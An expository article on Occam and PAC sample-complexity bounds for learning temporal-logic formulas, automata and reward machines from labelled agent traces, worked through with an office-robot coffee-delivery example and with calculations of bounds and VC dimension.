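# Occam and PAC Sample-Complexity Bounds for Learning Small Task Specifications

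## Task specifications, labelled traces and what counts as error

A task specification is a rule that accepts or rejects each run of an agent. Engineers write such rules as temporal-logic formulas, finite automata or reward machines, and use them to check what a robot or program has done, or to train it. Because the rules are hard to write by hand, several research groups have built programs that learn them from examples. A person marks some recorded runs as acceptable and others as unacceptable, and the program searches for a small rule that agrees with every mark. Sample-complexity bounds are theorems about how many marked runs such a program needs before its rule is likely to judge most new runs correctly. They are part of the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The bounds named after Occam's razor suit this problem because they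 apply to learners that output small rules.

### Policies and traces

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a probability distribution over actions for each state of the environment. The paper's running example is a robot in a building laid out as a grid. The robot moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee at one location, carries it to an office at another, and breaks any decoration it steps on.

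Specifications refer to atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a step of the run, rather than to grid cells. A labelling function maps each step to the set of propositions that hold at that step, and the finite sequence of these sets is the trace. Three propositions are enough here: f (the robot picks up coffee), g (it reaches the office) and n (it breaks a decoration). *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the robot starts beside the coffee machine, steps onto it, steps back and walks two cells down to the office. With these propositions, its trace is { }, {f}, { }, { }, {g}. Judging whether the robot has done the job requires the whole trace, because it could reach the same final position without coffee.

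### Formulas, automata and reward machines

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) treats a specification as simply the set of acceptable runs. Formulas and automata are ways to write down such a set.

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, builds formulas from propositions with the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators that refer to later steps:

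- X φ ("next"): there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now until just before that one.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step of the trace.

The last two are abbreviations: F φ stands for "true U φ", and G φ for "¬F ¬φ". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. Nested operators can mean something different on finite traces than on infinite runs. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that G F φ requires φ to recur forever on an infinite run, but requires φ to hold only at the last step of a finite one.

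Suppose the person who labels the office robot's traces has this rule in mind:

¬n U (f ∧ F g)

The target specification requires that the robot gets coffee at some step, reaches the office at that step or later, and breaks no decoration before getting the coffee. It allows the robot to break decorations afterwards, so the trace {f}, {n}, {g} satisfies it. The machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew for the same building is stricter and ends the run without reward whenever the robot breaks a decoration.

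A deterministic finite automaton expresses the same kind of rule as a diagram of states. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* gives the standard definition: a finite set of states, a start state, a set of input symbols, a transition function that maps each state and symbol to a next state, and a set of accepting states.<br>

 The automaton in that 2024 paper accepts a sequence if reading it to the end leaves the automaton in an accepting state. For the office robot each symbol is a set of propositions, and the target needs four states. The automaton starts in "no coffee yet". A step with f moves it to "carrying coffee", and a step with n but no f moves it to "failed", which it never leaves. From "carrying coffee", a step with g moves it to "done", the only accepting state, where it also stays. (A step with both f and g leads from the start directly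 to "done".)

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, but not every automaton has an equivalent LTLf formula. One of De Giacomo and Vardi's examples is the rule that a trace must have even length, which a two-state automaton can check but no LTLf formula can express.

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward at each transition. For the office robot, it outputs 1 on entering "done" and 0 otherwise. Reward machines are useful in practice because the reward depends on the history of the run, and the machine's state records the relevant part of that history. Given this state and the robot's position, a learning algorithm can treat the problem as an ordinary one in which only the current state matters.

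### Size, consistency and error

The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, though counting conventions vary. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, count a negated proposition such as ¬n as a single node, which gives the target size 6 (U, ¬n, ∧, f, F and g). Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, count distinct subformulas, which gives the target size 7 because n and ¬n count separately. The size of an automaton or reward machine is its number of states.

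The hypothesis class, H, is the set of specifications that the learner may return, for instance all LTLf formulas over f, g and n up to a given size. A specification is consistent with a sample of labelled traces if it accepts every trace labelled acceptable and rejects the rest. Neider and Gavran show that, with no limit on size, a consistent formula always exists as long as the labels do not contradict each other. The formula can be built by describing the first place where each pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable trace differs, then combining these descriptions. Such a formula only records the sample, so there is little reason to expect it to classify new traces correctly.

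This is the reason for preferring small specifications. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, require the learned machine to have as few states as any consistent one, and call this an Occam's razor strategy. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They suggest trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, using a propositional logic solver for each case.

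To ask how good the result is, one needs to say which new traces matter. Let D be the example distribution, the probability distribution from which the labelled traces come. The error of a learned specification h against a target t is the probability that the two disagree on a fresh trace w from the same source:

err_D(h, t) = Pr_{w ~ D}[h and t disagree on w]

The traces on which they disagree form the disagreement set. A trace in it that h accepts and t rejects is a false accept.

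The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that an unlucky sample leads to an error above ε. Ben David (2024) defines a class H as PAC learnable if some algorithm and some function m_H(ε, δ) meet this condition for every distribution D, every target in H and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given more than m_H(ε, δ) independent, correctly labelled traces from D, the algorithm returns a hypothesis whose error exceeds ε with probability less than δ. With both numbers at 0.05, fewer than one sample in twenty would produce a specification that misjudges more than 5% of new traces. The definition covers every D, but the sample and the new traces must come from the same one. It also assumes that the target lies in H, a condition known as realizability.

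### The refinement loop

In practice, learning a specification is one stage of a loop. A person labels some traces, and the learner returns a small specification consistent with them. A training algorithm then changes a policy so that more of its traces satisfy the specification. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe the aim of this stage as finding a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) lists several ways to connect the specification to training, one of which is to give a reward at the end of each run that the automaton accepts. The new policy produces new traces, the person may label some of them, and the learner searches again.

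Xu and colleagues run a version of this loop without a person. Their program starts with a guessed reward machine and uses it to train a policy. Whenever the rewards in an episode contradict the machine, the program stores the trace as a counterexample and infers a new smallest machine from all the counterexamples so far. They prove that the policy almost surely converges to an optimal one if episodes are long enough and the program can find a smallest machine each time.

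That result depends on the environment giving the true reward in every episode, so that any mistake the policy runs into shows up at once. When the labels come from a person, a false accept looks like success until somebody inspects that trace. The "may" in "may label some of them" therefore matters a great deal, because the trace might never be inspected.

### Two formulas for the office robot

Consider a rival to the target:

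F(f ∧ F g)

It requires coffee and then the office, and places no condition on decorations. Its size is 5, one less than the target's, and its automaton needs three states instead of four, since it has no use for "failed". Both formulas appear among Roy and Huang's benchmark targets, with n standing for plants. Suppose the person labels these traces in order:

| | Trace | What the robot does | Person's label | F(f ∧ F g) |
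|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { }, {f}, { }, {g} | gets coffee, then reaches the office | accept | accepts |
| 2 | { }, {f}, { }, { } | gets coffee, never reaches the office | reject | rejects |
| 3 | { }, {g}, {f}, { } | visits the office first, then gets coffee | reject | rejects |
| 4 | { }, { }, { }, {g} | reaches the office without coffee | reject | rejects |
| 5 | {n}, {f}, { }, {g} | breaks a decoration, then delivers coffee | reject | accepts |

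After four traces, both formulas fit every label, but a learner that minimizes size cannot return the target because the rival is smaller. No formula smaller than the rival fits. Traces 1 and 4 differ only in the coffee, and traces 1 and 2 only in the delivery, so a consistent formula must mention both f and g, and no formula with four nodes or fewer that mentions both agrees with all four labels. Another five-node formula, X(f ∧ F g), also fits; it requires coffee at exactly the second step. Neider and Gavran note that a sample can have several smallest consistent formulas that are not equivalent, and their learner does not rank them.

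Trace 5 differs from trace 1 only in the broken decoration at the start. The person rejects trace 5 but the rival specification accepts it, so the label rules out the rival.

Every trace that satisfies the target also satisfies the rival, so the rival can err only by false accepts. Its disagreement set consists of the traces in which the robot breaks a decoration before its first coffee and reaches the office at the same step as that coffee or later. The rival's error depends on D. Suppose D picks a length from one to six steps at random and then tosses a fair coin for each proposition at each step. The error is then about 16%, and a few dozen labelled traces will almost certainly include one that exposes it. If the traces come instead from a person who steers the robot around every decoration, the error is zero, and no number of such traces will distinguish the two formulas. Yet a policy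 trained on the rival has no incentive to be careful, and may break decorations that the demonstrator always avoided.

Real learners must make this choice among far more than two formulas, without knowing the target. If a small specification fits all m labelled traces, how wrong can it be, and on which traces?

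## The Occam bound for a finite class of specifications

A small specification that fits every label can still be wrong. But the number of small specifications is limited, and a badly wrong one is unlikely to fit many random traces. The Occam bound uses these two facts to limit the error. It holds for any finite hypothesis class, and *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor* (Kanade, 2017) proves it in half a page.

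### The proof

Let H be a finite hypothesis class that contains the target t. A person correctly labels m traces drawn independently from an example distribution D (noisy labels need a different bound). The learner returns a member of H consistent with all m labels. Call a specification bad if its error is above ε. The proof bounds the probability that some bad specification in H fits the whole sample.

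A single bad specification, chosen before the traces are drawn, agrees with the target on a random trace with probability less than 1 − ε. Because the traces are independent, it agrees on all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. For example, the office-robot rival F(f ∧ F g) has an error of about 16% on coin-toss traces, so it fits 20 such traces with probability 0.84^20, or about 3%.

That figure does not apply to the specification that the learner returns, because the learner picks it after seeing the labels. Among enough bad candidates, one will probably fit by luck. The union bound deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. H contains at most |H| bad specifications, so

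Pr[some bad specification fits all m traces] ≤ |H| (1 − ε)^m ≤ |H| e^(−εm)

The last step uses the inequality 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε). The right-hand side is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many traces, every bad specification contradicts at least one label with probability at least 1 − δ. Any consistent specification the learner returns then has an error of at most ε, regardless of how the learner searches or which consistent specification it chooses. Solving for ε gives the error bound for a sample of m traces, ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m. For an infinite class, the VC dimension plays the role of ln|H|.

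### Five million candidate formulas

Roy and Huang's program builds LTLf formulas over three propositions by combining smaller formulas into larger ones, and it discards some obvious duplicates such as F F φ. They report that it generated up to 5.1 million formulas with a limit of eight nodes. The natural logarithm of 5.1 million is 15.44, and ln(1/δ) is 3.00 when δ = 0.05. For an error of at most 0.05, the bound is therefore 18.44 / 0.05, or 369, random traces.

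The table repeats the calculation for other size limits, with δ = 0.05 throughout. The counts for six and seven nodes are averages over runs, the count for eight is the largest that Roy and Huang report, and the count for nine comes from a single run.

| Size limit | Formulas generated | Traces needed for ε = 0.05 | Error bound from 100 traces | Error bound from 20 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55,800 | 279 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
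| 7 | 536,000 | 324 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 5.1 million | 369 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 31.4 million | 406 | 0.20 | above 1 |

Labels for 20 random traces give almost no assurance, because the bound on the error is higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip. The bound is loose partly because it replaces 1 − ε with e^(−ε). Without that step, the eight-node bound is 0.17 for 100 traces and 0.60 for 20, which is still above 0.5.

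The bound grows slowly, however, as the class expands. Raising the limit from eight nodes to nine increased the program's running time from about 9 seconds to 70 but added only 37 traces to the bound. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2021) shows that, for a slightly simpler language, the number of formulas with k nodes grows exponentially, roughly like 7^k. The required sample therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the formula, with each extra node adding ln 7 / 0.05, or about 39, traces.

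The figure of 369 is pessimistic because many of the 5.1 million formulas are different ways to write the same rule. Equivalent formulas fit the same traces, but the union bound counts each one separately. If only one in a hundred expressed a distinct rule, 277 traces would be enough. Roy and Huang's learner needed only about 21 labels on average to identify seven-node targets. The bound does not apply to that result, because the learner chooses traces that separate the remaining candidates instead of sampling at random.

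Checking a single specification fixed in advance, for which |H| = 1, requires 60 traces. The other 309 traces in the bound are needed because the learner chooses from 5.1 million formulas after seeing the labels.

None of these numbers shows where the errors lie. The bound limits the total probability of the disagreement set under D, so the errors of a specification that meets a 5% bound could all be false accepts.

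### Bounds without a fixed size limit

The proof requires a class that does not depend on the labels. This is a problem for a learner that tries one size after another, as Xu and colleagues suggest, because the size at which it stops depends on what the person accepted and rejected. Dividing δ among the specifications in advance, with larger shares for shorter ones, solves this problem.

Write each specification as a string of bits, in such a way that no specification's string is the beginning of another's. If h takes b(h) bits, the sum of 2^(−b(h)) over all specifications is at most 1, even when there are infinitely many of them. (This is the Kraft inequality.) Give h a share δ · 2^(−b(h)) of the permitted failure probability, and its own error limit:

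ε(h) = (b(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If the error of h exceeds ε(h), h fits all m traces with probability at most e^(−ε(h)m), which equals δ · 2^(−b(h)). These probabilities sum to at most δ over all specifications. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent specification h has error at most ε(h). Each extra bit in b(h) requires ln 2 / ε more traces, or about 14 when ε = 0.05.

Roy and Huang's formulas use 13 symbols: three propositions, their three negations and seven operators. Four bits are enough for each symbol, and writing every operator before its arguments makes it clear where a formula ends. The rival F(f ∧ F g) then takes 20 bits, and the target ¬n U (f ∧ F g) takes 24. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 takes 338 traces for the rival and 393 for the target. With a limit of six nodes fixed beforehand, each would need only 279.

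A less wasteful scheme gives all formulas of up to k nodes a joint share of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares also add up to δ. The six-node target then needs 354 traces, 75 more than if the right size were known in advance.

In either scheme, the code or the shares must be fixed before anyone sees the labels. Otherwise, one could assign a one-bit string to whichever formula the learner chose and get a tight bound for it.

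### Occam algorithms and the converse

A learner often cannot find the smallest consistent hypothesis in a reasonable time. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, proved that a nearly smallest one is good enough. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, state the theorem with two exponents. Let n be the length of an example and s the number of bits in the shortest description of the target. An (α, β)-Occam algorithm, with α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1, always returns a consistent hypothesis of at most

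(n · s)^α · m^β bits

If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, it is an efficient PAC learner. For some constant a, the following number of examples is enough:

m ≥ a · [ (1/ε) log(1/δ) + ((n · s)^α / ε)^(1/(1−β)) ]

The theorem follows from the finite-class bound. The number of possible outputs is about 2 to the power (n · s)^α · m^β, so ln|H| is proportional to that exponent, and εm has to exceed it by some constant factor. Because β is below 1, this happens once m is large enough. Solving for m gives the exponent 1/(1 − β).

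The exponent β controls how fast the output may grow with the sample. At β = 1 the learner could store the sample in a table, which takes n + 1 bits per example and has no predictive value. Neider and Gavran's formula that separates every accepted trace from every rejected one stores the sample in a similar way.

The theorem still holds when β is strictly between 0 and 1, but it can require many more examples than when β = 0. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 2003) gives a version with explicit constants. For a 24-bit target and ε = δ = 0.05, its formula gives 666 examples if the learner's output never exceeds 24 bits, and about 443,000 if the output may reach 24√m bits (β = 1/2).

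Fijalkow and Lagarde present an Occam algorithm for temporal-logic formulas built only from X and ∧, which require particular symbols at particular steps. The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the step that rules out the most remaining rejected traces. The resulting formula is at most log n times as large as the smallest consistent one, where n is now the number of rejected traces. This meets the Occam definition because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of m. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, even though finding the smallest such formula is NP-hard.

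Board and Pitt (1992) proved in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* that learning requires this sort of compression for classes that are closed under exception lists. In such a class, one can take any hypothesis, reverse its answers on a finite list of examples, and efficiently obtain another member of the class. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, lists deterministic finite automata and Boolean formulas as examples. Unrestricted LTLf also qualifies, since a formula can be extended with descriptions of individual traces to add or exclude. A class capped at eight nodes does not, because the extended formula may exceed the cap.

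Board and Pitt's proof runs a PAC learner on examples drawn uniformly from the m examples in the sample, with an error parameter that shrinks as m grows. The resulting hypothesis is wrong on relatively few of the m examples, and the exception list corrects those. The corrected hypothesis is consistent with the sample and much shorter than a table of it. In the original version, the permitted complexity of the output also depended on δ, but Keinath-Esmail later removed that dependence.

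Li and colleagues replace the length of the output with its Kolmogorov complexity given the target, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the output when given the target as input. The learner does not know the target, but the proof fixes the target and only has to count the outputs the learner might produce for it.

The standard learner for conjunctions ("x₁ and not x₃ and …") shows why this can help. It starts with every variable and every negated variable, and deletes each one that an accepted example contradicts. It never deletes any part of the target, so its output is the target plus any leftovers. A long target leaves little room for leftovers, so there are few possible outputs, even though each one is long. Li and colleagues conclude that this learner often needs fewer examples than a greedy one designed to return short conjunctions, though the greedy learner is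 better when the target is short.

Their version does not depend on the notation for hypotheses, apart from additive constants. However, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the theorem is more useful for proofs than for checking a particular sample of traces. They also extend the converse to classes in which the majority vote of any three hypotheses is also in the class, and to learners with any running time.

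### What smallness contributes

The finite-class proof uses the number of candidate formulas, not their size. The same bound would apply to 5.1 million forty-node formulas chosen at random, provided they were fixed before any labels were seen. If one of them fitted 369 random traces, its error would be at most 5% with the same confidence.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, makes this point with an extreme example. He numbers all classification rules and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than the number of examples. Almost all the remaining rules are enormous programs, but there are so few of them that one that fits the data is very likely to have a low error. In Shalizi's view, the guarantee comes entirely from restricting the search space, and short rules help only because there are few short strings.

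The number of candidates within a size limit depends on the specification language. The office-robot target is one of about 55,800 formulas with up to six nodes, which gives a bound of 279 traces. Expressed as an automaton, the same target needs four states. Three propositions give eight possible sets of propositions at each step, so a four-state automaton has 32 transitions, each with four possible destinations, and 16 possible sets of accepting states. That makes 2^68 automata, many of them equivalent, and the bound rises to 1,003 traces, although the target and the person's labels are the same. Automata are better suited to some other rules, such as the requirement that a trace have even length. A designer can also make the target very small by adding a special operator for "deliver coffee without breaking anything first" to the language.

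Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues from similar observations that the theorem does not support the principle of favouring simpler hypotheses. Herrmann proves a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" learner restricted to the most complex hypotheses in a class. If the original theorem justified favouring simpler hypotheses, the parallel one would equally justify favouring complex ones.

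Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that "the most complex hypotheses" may not exist, because a rule can have infinitely many, increasingly long representations. Shalizi disagrees and thinks the Anti-Occam learner is well defined but depends on the representation, as ordinary Occam algorithms do.

Another part of Keinath-Esmail and Louis's reply seems stronger. An Occam algorithm's size limit is never below the size of the target, so the target is always among the candidates, whereas an arbitrary set of equally many hypotheses may leave it out. In practice, a learner that raises its size limit step by step will find a consistent formula by the time it reaches the target's size, but the lottery list of forty-node formulas will probably contain nothing that fits. Keinath-Esmail and Louis still agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not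 make simpler hypotheses more credible. They regard the preference for short descriptions as a practical way to organize a search when little is known about the target.

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a qualified justification of the razor. In this account, simplicity is a property of a whole class of hypotheses, and the theory justifies a choice only relative to the class adopted. This fits the mathematics well. Someone with reason to think that a rule needs at most eight nodes has reason to search the class of formulas up to that size instead of a much larger one. Within that class, though, the finite-class bound is the same for a five-node formula and an eight-node formula.

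In the office robot example, when the target and its smaller rival both fit the same sample, the description-length version of the bound gives the rival a lower error limit. This is a stronger guarantee about the rival's error, but it does not make the rival more likely to be the rule the person had in mind.

### The difficulty of finding a small specification

The bound covers the number of labels needed but not the computing time. It holds for any consistent member of a small class, but finding one can take a very long time. Fijalkow and Lagarde credit Gold with proving in 1978 that finding a smallest consistent automaton is hard. In 1993 Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a consistent automaton whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the smallest one.

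Temporal formulas are not much easier to learn. Fijalkow and Lagarde proved that the learning problem is NP-complete for several fragments of linear temporal logic, including the one with only X and ∧ and the one with only F and ∧. *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2025) extended this to any fragment that allows unlimited use of at least one binary operator, such as ∧, ∨ or U.

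Most of the proofs use examples in which a single step repeats forever, so time plays almost no part and the difficulty is choosing which few propositions to mention. Suppose the accepted examples correspond to the groups {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4}, and proposition a_i holds in an example if its group contains i. In the one rejected example, none of these propositions holds. The formula a₁ ∨ a₄ separates them because every group contains 1 or 4. Finding a short formula of this kind means finding a small set that shares an element with every group, which is a classic NP-complete problem. The problem for linear temporal logic becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of two-argument operators is limited in advance and temporal ones such as U are excluded.

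These results concern how the work grows with problem size, and small cases can still be quick. Roy and Huang's search never took more than 11 seconds with a limit of eight nodes, but it took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory with nine.

A learner can sometimes save computing time by searching a larger class, but it then needs more labels. Kanade gives an example from Boolean logic in which the target is three conjunctions joined by "or". Finding a consistent formula of the same form is NP-complete. But every such formula is equivalent to one made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins three literals by "or", and finding a consistent formula of that form is easy. With n variables, the number of candidates rises from at most 2^(6n) to as many as 2^(8n³). For ten variables and ε = δ = 0.05, the Occam bound rises from 892 examples to about 111,000. When a person has to label every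 trace, the harder computation will usually be the better choice.

### Consistent learners with and without a guarantee

A learner can fit every label, use a language that has small formulas, and still generalize very badly. In *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) proved this for description logics, which are languages for defining concepts over a database of facts. In the simple language they studied, a concept can require a thing to have certain properties and to stand in certain relations to other things that satisfy further concepts.

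Their method, bounded fitting, looks for a consistent concept of size 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and stops at the first success. It is an Occam algorithm, and the number of examples it needs grows only linearly with the size of the target. They compared it with learners that return the most specific consistent concept, the most general one, or one with the least nesting. They proved that no polynomial number of examples is enough for any of these three in the worst case.

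In the proof for the most general concept, the target describes a chain of n things, each of which has both property A and property B. Requiring only one of the two properties at each link gives 2^n weaker concepts. For each weaker concept, ten Cate and colleagues construct a negative example such that this concept is the most general one that rejects it. The example distribution is uniform over these 2^n negative examples.

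The learner returns the conjunction of the weaker concepts that belong to the examples it has seen. This conjunction rejects those examples and accepts all others. A chain of 20 links has about a million examples, and after 500,000 labels the learner is still wrong more than half the time. All of its errors are false accepts.

The Occam bound explains this failure. Each set of observed examples leads to a different conjunction, so the learner has 2^(2^n) possible outputs, and ln|H| is proportional to 2^n. The learner's output grows with the sample, much like a table. Bounded fitting would never return anything longer than the target, which is short.

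A concept with little nesting may look simple, but the result for nesting depth shows that a limit on depth still leaves far too many candidates. Small details of an algorithm can matter as much. Ten Cate and colleagues analysed two breadth-first searches that both start from the most general concept and make it gradually more specific. One search can move to any more specific concept of up to about twice the current size, and it generalizes from a polynomial number of examples. The other can take only the smallest possible logical steps. It finds a most general consistent concept whenever one exists, but it is not guaranteed to generalize from a polynomial number of examples.

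On ordinary data the difference can disappear. Ten Cate and colleagues compared their bounded-fitting program, SPELL, with an older learner, ELTL, on facts about films and famous people. Median accuracy on unseen examples was 80% for SPELL and 77% for ELTL with five training examples, and 98% for both with 75. Nobody had proved a guarantee for ELTL, but ten Cate and colleagues suspect that some of its heuristics favour small concepts, which might make it an Occam algorithm too.

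## VC dimension of automata, temporal formulas and signal templates

The Occam bound depends on the number of candidate specifications, so it is useless when that number is infinite. This happens when specifications contain a parameter that can take any real value, such as α in the rule "always stay more than α metres from people".

A computer stores α in a fixed number of bits, which makes the class finite again, but the bound then grows with every bit, including those that never affect a label. With 64 bits for α and ε = δ = 0.05, it requires 948 traces. A direct argument shows that 74 are enough. Whether a trace satisfies the rule depends only on the robot's closest approach to a person. Let one group be the traces whose closest approach is just above the true threshold, extending far enough to make up 5% of the example distribution, and let a second group be the corresponding 5% just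 below it. If the sample includes a trace from each group, any α that fits the labels has an error of at most 5%. The probability of missing at least one group is at most 2(1 − ε)^m, which is below 0.05 for m = 74.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends this idea to other classes. It measures a class by the size of the largest set of traces that the class can label in every possible way, rather than by how many members the class has.

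### Shattering and the sample bound

Suppose a rule requires the office robot to deliver coffee between a and b seconds after the start, and the learner chooses a and b. The robot delivered after 30 seconds in one recorded run and after 50 seconds in another. Depending on a and b, the rule can accept both runs, neither, only the first, or only the second. The class of such rules therefore shatters these two runs, meaning it can label them in every possible way. It cannot shatter three runs, because no interval includes the shortest and longest delivery times but leaves out the one between.

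The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of traces it shatters, which is 2 here. If a class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its dimension is infinite. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) show that the class of rules made of up to s separate intervals has dimension 2s.

Shattering d traces requires at least 2^d different specifications, so the VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂|H|. For Roy and Huang's 5.1 million formulas with up to eight nodes, this bound is 22. Without a size limit, the VC dimension of LTLf is infinite, because Neider and Gavran's construction produces a formula that fits any labelling of any finite set of distinct traces.

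The number of adjustable parameters in a class is a poor guide to its VC dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of classifiers that label each point by the sign of a sine wave with one adjustable frequency. This class has infinite VC dimension because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points.

A finite dimension helps because of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. It states that a class of dimension d can label m traces in at most

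C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

ways, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i traces out of m. The delivery rule can therefore label 100 traces in at most 5,051 ways, out of 2^100 conceivable ones. This suggests applying the union bound to labellings instead of specifications. However, the possible labellings depend on which traces are in the sample, and the union bound needs a list that is fixed in advance.

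The standard proof solves this problem with an imaginary second sample of m traces. If a specification has error above ε, it will probably misjudge at least εm/2 of the traces in the second sample. Now pool the 2m traces and split them at random into two halves, which is equivalent to drawing the two samples separately. The probability that all the misjudged traces fall in the second half, so that the specification fits the first half perfectly, is at most 2^(−εm/2). The pooled traces are fixed before the split, and the class can label them in roughly (2m)^d ways at most. The union bound then gives, up to a small constant factor,

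Pr[some bad specification fits all m traces] ≤ (2m)^d · 2^(−εm/2)

The first factor grows like a power of m while the second shrinks exponentially, so a large enough sample brings the product below δ. Blumer and colleagues prove that any learner that returns a consistent member of the class has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

For ε = δ = 0.05, this requires about 1,284 traces for each unit of dimension, or 2,568 for the delivery rule. A direct argument by Blumer and colleagues shows that 148 are enough for a learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the accepted examples.

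They also prove a lower bound. For ε below 1/2, no learner of any kind can give the guarantee for every example distribution if m is smaller than

max( ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)) )

The second term comes from a distribution that is uniform over d shattered traces. There are 2^d possible targets on these traces, and of those that fit the sample, exactly half accept any given trace missing from it. Any prediction for a missing trace is therefore wrong for half of these targets, so a learner that has seen at most m of the d traces has an average error of at least (d − m)/(2d) over the possible targets. A later result that Blumer and colleagues cite raises this term to (d − 1)/(32ε) for small ε and δ.

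The upper and lower bounds then differ by a constant factor and a factor of log(1/ε). *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits Hanneke with removing the logarithmic factor in 2016, which leaves a sample size proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. However, Hanneke's learner takes a majority vote among many hypotheses, and the result may not be a small specification.

Even for a finite class, the VC dimension can give a smaller sample bound than counting the rules. Blumer and colleagues consider rules that give each of n yes-or-no features a weight and accept if the total passes a threshold. There are between 2^(n(n−1)/2) and 2^(n²) such rules, so counting gives a sample size that grows with n². Their VC dimension is at most n + 1, which gives a sample size that grows with n. Because of the constants, however, the Occam bound with 2^(n²) as the count stays smaller at ε = δ = 0.05 until n reaches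 94.

### Automata over many propositions

For automata, counting is both simple and nearly as good as the VC dimension. The earlier count of four-state automata extends to n states and k letters, where a letter is one of the possible sets of propositions at a step: there are at most n^(kn) · 2^n such automata. With p propositions, k = 2^p. With five states and three propositions, it takes about 98 bits to specify one automaton, and the Occam bound is 1,417 traces for ε = δ = 0.05. More propositions quickly make matters worse:

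| Propositions | Letters | Bits for a five-state automaton | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 28 | 452 |
| 2 | 4 | 51 | 774 |
| 3 | 8 | 98 | 1,417 |
| 5 | 32 | 377 | 5,280 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,893 | 164,936 |

A reward machine that gives a reward of 0 or 1 on each transition needs somewhat more examples, because the learner must choose kn rewards instead of which of the n states accept. With five states and three propositions, the bound rises from 1,417 examples to 1,902.

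Formulas avoid most of this growth. If a designer adds seven propositions that don't appear in the office-robot target, the code for formulas needs five bits per symbol instead of four, and the description-length bound for the target rises from 393 traces to 476. The bound for four-state automata rises from 1,003 traces to 113,681, because every automaton must define transitions for each of 1,024 letters, even if the extra propositions make no difference.

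Some of this sample requirement is unavoidable for the class of all automata. A two-state automaton can accept any subset of the k single-step traces by sending the chosen letters to an accepting state and the rest to a rejecting one, so two-state automata shatter all k traces. With ten propositions, the dimension is at least 1,024. By the lower bound of Blumer and colleagues, no learner can then guarantee ε = δ = 0.05 under every example distribution from 824 traces.

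A particular distribution may require far fewer traces. If only 20 of the 1,024 letters ever occur in the building, transitions on the others don't affect the error, and the bound for five states drops from 164,936 traces to 3,349.

Ishigami and Tani (1993), in *The VC-Dimensions of Finite Automata with N States*, worked out how the dimension grows. For deterministic automata with a fixed number of letters k, it is

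(k − 1 + o(1)) n log n

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. The logarithm of the simple count is about kn log n, so the two differ by only about n log n. Most of this difference comes from counting the same machine several times. Renumbering the states other than the start state does not change what an automaton accepts, so each five-state automaton with no superfluous states appears 4! = 24 times in the count. Removing the duplicates lowers the bound from 1,417 traces to 1,354. The general VC bound would be far worse, since it multiplies a dimension of this order by 1,284.

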